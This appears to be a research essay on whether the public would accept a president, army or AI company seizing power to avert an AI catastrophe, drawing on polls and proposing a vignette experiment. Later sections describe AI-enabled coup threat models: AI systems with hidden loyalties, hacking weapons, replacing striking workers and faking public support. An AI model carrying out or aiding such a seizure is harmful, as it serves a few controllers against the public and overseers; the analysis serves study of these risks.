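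Independent experts are the most trusted group in both polls, but they have no soldiers, police or data centers with which to take power. A custodian could try to gain the public's trust by appointing a council of scientists. This might work better on some people than on others. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself is not a polarized issue.

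### Can a forecast justify a takeover?

Most of the acceptance that pollsters have measured is for taking power from rulers who abuse it. A custodian who promises to prevent an AI catastrophe is instead appealing to a future danger. Citizens can see whether food has become expensive or bombs are going off, but they can't inspect an AI model and work out whether it will escape human control next year. If no catastrophe followed the seizure, they couldn't tell whether the custodian had prevented one or the danger had never been real.

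People couldn't see a predicted AI catastrophe for themselves, which would probably seriously weaken it as a justification for seizing power. Peruvians and Tunisians could see the emergencies their presidents cited, and an AI forecast is closer to the claims that failed to persuade people in Myanmar and South Korea. The comparison with South Korea is imperfect, though, because many Koreans thought President Yoon's claims were false, whereas a third of Americans already consider AI a serious threat to human survival.

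Respondents in Chu and colleagues' experiment slightly preferred safety to elections, but they had no reason to doubt the danger they read about. A custodian who seized power to prevent an AI catastrophe would first have to convince people that the danger was real.

How much this matters is easy to illustrate. Suppose 60% of the people who believe there is a serious danger would accept a takeover, and 20% of everyone else would. If a third of the public believes in the danger, total acceptance is:

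(1/3 × 60%) + (2/3 × 20%) = 33%.

Suppose 60% of people who are convinced of the danger would accept a takeover, compared with 20% of everyone else. If a disaster convinced 80% of the public, overall acceptance would rise to 52%, even though neither group had become more willing to accept a takeover. The 60% and 20% are hypothetical, and a real disaster would probably change them too.

Campaigners face the same difficulty when they ask for much less than a takeover. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) discusses telling the public about AI's nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships, rather than about catastrophe.

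#### When would the danger be over?

Most people who accept a takeover in principle want civilian rule to return. A custodian's promise to leave is harder to believe in an AI emergency, because the emergency has no obvious end. A takeover justified by a rigged election can end with a new election, and one justified by an insurgency can end when the insurgents surrender. But after a custodian shuts down a dangerous AI system, people will still know how to build one and computers will keep getting cheaper, so the custodian could always say it was too early to leave.

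The leader of such a seizure might seem more trustworthy if he tied his departure to an event that others could confirm, such as the start of international inspections. Even then, he would control whether the inspections started. Burkina Faso's junta extended its own transition by five years, even though its enemy was more visible than an AI threat would be.

#### Adding a charge of corruption

A custodian could avoid some of these problems by accusing politicians of selling out to AI companies. This would make the justification less like a forecast and more like a claim of abuse, which is the kind people accept most readily in surveys.

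Americans seem receptive to accusations of corruption. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that "corrupt government officials" again ranked first in Chapman University's annual survey of fears in spring 2026. AI harming the political process ranked third. In LAPOP's 2013 wording experiment, Americans considered corruption a far better reason for a coup than crime or unemployment. Fighting corruption would probably be a more persuasive justification than preventing extinction, particularly for an army or another outsider. It would do little for a sitting president, who would be accusing his own government, unless he could direct the accusation at Congress.

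#### Are there lawful alternatives?

A custodian also has to argue that ordinary procedures have failed. That argument became harder to make in the United States in November 2026, when Democrats won sizeable majorities in both houses of Congress after many of their candidates promised stronger oversight of AI. The Business Times opinion article *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* urges the new Congress to pause development of the most advanced models.

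On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency". Only the president can formally declare one, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), which also reports that Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* quotes him demanding immediate action from Congress. He was using the language of emergency to ask for legislation, so someone could agree with him about the danger and still oppose a seizure of power, at least while Congress can still act. Repeated vetoes or a deadlock could weaken the objection that legislation is still possible.

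### Would fear make a custodian welcome?

There is a reasonable case that a seizure of power justified as preventing an AI catastrophe would win public support. Most Americans are worried about human survival, and about eight in ten told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Some are already only weakly attached to democratic procedure. PsyPost's *Millions of Americans support arresting president's critics and suspending Congress* describes a 2025 survey in which a third of adults would trade democracy for a leader who shared their values and interests.

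People may also care more about what a leader does than about whether he follows the usual procedure. *Executive Power in Crisis* (Lowande and Rogowski 2021) reports an experiment with more than 8,000 US adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. It found no evidence that people judged policies differently if the president imposed them alone instead of going through the legislature. If the same is true of AI, many people who want a pause might accept one by decree. But an order that bypasses Congress on one policy is a much smaller step than closing Congress.

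The opposing argument is that a custodian would become the thing people fear. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Anyone who took control of the most powerful AI systems to prevent their misuse would have to convince people that he would not misuse them himself. In Morning Consult's poll, 53% were very concerned about the government using AI for mass surveillance, and a custodian searching for secret AI projects would probably need a great deal of surveillance.

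This second argument seems stronger when the custodian has only a warning to offer. Fear helps him only if frightened people also trust him, and in the United States in 2026 the two groups overlapped little. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to fear extinction, but they were also more likely to oppose emergency laws under a Republican president. If a Democratic president made the same claim, many Democrats would have both fear and party loyalty as reasons to accept it, while Republicans, who were less afraid and loyal to the other party, would have two reasons to reject it. The general level of fear in a country may therefore matter less than how afraid the custodian's own supporters are.

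A real disaster could change this calculation, at least briefly. Fear would spread well beyond people already worried about AI, and leaders often gain support early in a crisis.

### Three custodians in two situations

The table gives the most likely response to each of three possible custodians and the condition that would make that response likely. "Visible mass harm" means something like an AI-driven attack that shut down hospitals and killed thousands of people. "Expert warning alone" means that prominent scientists expect a catastrophe but nothing has happened to ordinary people.

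| Custodian | After visible mass harm | On expert warning alone |
|---|---|---|
| President who exceeds his emergency powers | Support at first, if people don't blame him for the disaster (moderate confidence) | Division by party, with acquiescence if daily life and elections continue and resistance if he closes the legislature (moderate confidence for the division, low for the rest) |
| Army | Support if the government has collapsed or looks responsible, resistance if it is still working (low confidence) | Resistance if the government is popular or recently elected, acquiescence if it is despised and the army trusted (moderate confidence) |
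| AI company | Resistance if its own systems did the harm, acquiescence if only it seems able to stop the attack (low confidence) | Resistance if people notice, acquiescence if they don't (low confidence) |

#### A president

A president has the best chance of winning support because he already has loyal voters and is the leader people would rally around. He could also take many steps toward seizing power before anyone was sure he had broken the law.

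The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* reports that many US state laws define an emergency so broadly that any "man-made" threat to life or property counts, and then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property. Cato, a libertarian think tank, argues that fear of AI could accustom officials and the public to such powers before any emergency occurs. If a president used such powers to take over gradually, opponents would have no single night on which to gather outside parliament, as they did in South Korea, so the public would be more likely to acquiesce.

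Acceptance of emergency powers doesn't always last. Pennsylvania's governor used them during the pandemic, and in 2021 voters amended the state constitution to limit emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

It would have been awkward for Trump to justify a seizure this way in late 2026, because he had called warnings about AI a "hoax". Boak reports that he also said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Like a custodian, he was asking people to rely on one man's judgment, but he was doing so to reject new controls. If he then declared an AI emergency, some people might find the warning more credible because it came from a skeptic, while others would suspect it was an excuse to take power. No poll shows which reaction would be more common.

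#### An army

Trust in the armed forces was more strongly associated with accepting a coup than any other attitude Cassell and colleagues measured in the Americas. That may not hold for a coup justified as preventing an AI catastrophe. People can picture soldiers arresting corrupt ministers more easily than testing software, and only 14% of Morning Consult's respondents trusted the military most with decisions about AI.

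Visible harm would make soldiers look more useful. If hospitals had no power and shops had no food, an army could deliver fuel and guard warehouses. But Americans in Blankshain and colleagues' survey preferred having soldiers hand out supplies over having them keep order. The government would probably have to fail so badly that few people wanted to defend it before an army could remove it.

In countries where people trust the army and despise the government, an AI warning might be enough for them to go along with a seizure, but mainly because they would be glad to see the government go. Pollsters could easily mistake this for belief in the warning.

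#### An AI company

No company like this has ever claimed to hold national power on the public's behalf, so any prediction is mostly guesswork. The obvious objection would be that the company had helped create the danger. The company would also have no election victory to point to, no party, and no soldiers with a reputation for defending the country.

Americans support some independence for AI companies. In Morning Consult's poll, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products even if the government disagrees. In the same poll, 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, while 29% thought they should have to give the military full access. A company that refused a dangerous government order might therefore be popular, but its support would probably fall quickly if it started giving orders to the government.

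A company could also act without most people realizing. It might secretly disable its competitors' systems and announce months later that it had prevented a disaster. Nobody could resist in time, but this would be acquiescence only in the weakest sense, because people can't decide whether to oppose something they don't know about.

### Would public support matter less if AI did the work?

Public opinion would probably matter less once AI systems could replace the people a custodian depends on. The public influences coups mainly by changing what soldiers expect one another to do, and a custodian with such systems would need fewer soldiers.

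*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) identifies three main risks: AI systems loyal to the head of an institution, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful systems. In the extreme case, one person could have millions of AI systems working for him.

Someone who controlled AI systems could have them design autonomous weapons without human engineers, who might refuse or tell a journalist. The systems could instead hack into robots and weapons the army was already using. Forethought points out that controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

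AI could make public resistance much less effective. In South Korea, the soldiers' restraint probably helped to save the National Assembly, but a machine could be made to push past an unarmed crowd. In Myanmar, doctors and railway workers went on strike after the coup. A strike would put less pressure on a custodian if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Rozenshtein (2025) makes a related argument about ordinary government in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, which says that human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations.

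Public support would still matter in the early stages of an AI-enabled seizure, and would matter least once the seizure was well advanced. Until a custodian has reliable machines, he needs people to build them, run the data centers and keep the electricity on. These people can refuse, and refusing is easier when they expect friends and neighbors to approve of it. Foreign governments may also treat an unpopular regime differently.

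Forethought also notes that company executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the best AI systems on security grounds. The catastrophe argument might therefore have most of its effect before any open seizure. People might accept a sensible-sounding rule about who may use a dangerous system without seeing that it brought a takeover closer. A poll about coups wouldn't detect this, because the rule wouldn't look like a coup.

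#### Could AI manufacture support?

A custodian could use persuasive AI to change what people believe, or to make support look larger than it is. Faking support is easier, because one operator could run thousands of accounts praising the seizure, write letters to newspapers, and produce videos of cheering crowds. AI programs could also pose as ordinary citizens in online surveys.

Fake online support would be most useful in the first hours, when officials were trying to guess which side would win. If they knew anyone could produce it easily, they should ignore it, as they would a crowd the plotters had paid. But they would then have to ignore genuine online opposition too. A custodian could dismiss real protests as fabricated, leaving his opponents unable to show how many they were.

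In Morning Consult's poll, 56% of people were strongly concerned about AI being used to spread misinformation or manipulate public opinion, more than for any other issue. This suspicion may protect them against some fake material, but it may also make them doubt accurate reports. Pollsters could reduce the problem by interviewing people face to face, as Afrobarometer does, and by publishing enough detail for others to check the sample. But even honest interviews would include any opinions that AI had genuinely changed.

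### An experiment that would test the question directly

A vignette experiment could measure how much each of these features affects acceptance of an AI seizure:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Custodian | The president, the army or a leading AI company |
| Harm | An AI system has caused thousands of deaths, or leading scientists warn that one soon could |
| End date | Six months from now, or when the danger has passed |
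| Outside oversight | A panel of judges and independent scientists can end the takeover at any time, or nobody can |
| Lawful alternative | The legislature is ready to vote on emergency safety rules this week, or it is deadlocked |

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions. The oversight and end-date features resemble Cato's proposals for state emergencies, which would require an expiry date and legislative approval within a short period, such as 14 days.

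The story would have to say exactly what the custodian does, such as suspending the legislature and taking control of the country's largest data centers. A researcher who publishes online as rkennedy01 warns that respondents may take a vaguer word like "force" to mean anything from a coup or an assassination to lawful impeachment. The story should also leave out the word "coup", since most Egyptians who supported the army in 2013 didn't think it had carried out a coup.

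Respondents would first say whether the takeover was justified. They should also say what they would do in response, because someone can call a seizure wrong and still do nothing to oppose it. Asking whether they think the danger is real and whether they expect the custodian to leave on time would help explain their answers. If oversight raised acceptance, for instance, the researchers would want to know whether people felt protected against the custodian or had merely inferred that the scientists on the oversight panel believed him.

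#### How many people would it need?

Suppose 40% of people accept a takeover with one version of a feature and 45% with another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

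The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With acceptance of 40% and 45%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2400 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

For 35% and 40%, the answer is about 1,470. A 5-point difference near 40% therefore takes about 1,500 people per group.

Each of the 4,500 respondents would read one of the 48 versions, so 1,500 people would read about each of the three custodians. The other features have two options each, with 2,250 people reading about each option. To find the effect of an end date, the researchers would compare everyone who read about a six-month takeover with everyone who read about an open-ended one, whatever else was in their stories. With groups of 2,250, the experiment could detect a difference of about 4 points.

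The experiment would be much worse at showing how features combine. For example, visible harm might help a president a great deal and an AI company hardly at all, since people might blame the company. With 4,500 respondents, it would have an 80% chance of detecting that contrast only if the two effects differed by about 10 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 18,000 people.

Some respondents could read about the real president instead of a fictional one, which would show how much partisanship changes their answers. Researchers should also run the experiment in several countries, including some that have had recent coups.

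One of the vignettes could then become a regular survey question. AI incidents happen without warning, so one may eventually occur while a survey is under way. Researchers could compare answers from the days before and after the incident, as Osaki and Shoji did with Guinea's coup, to see how people respond to a real danger.
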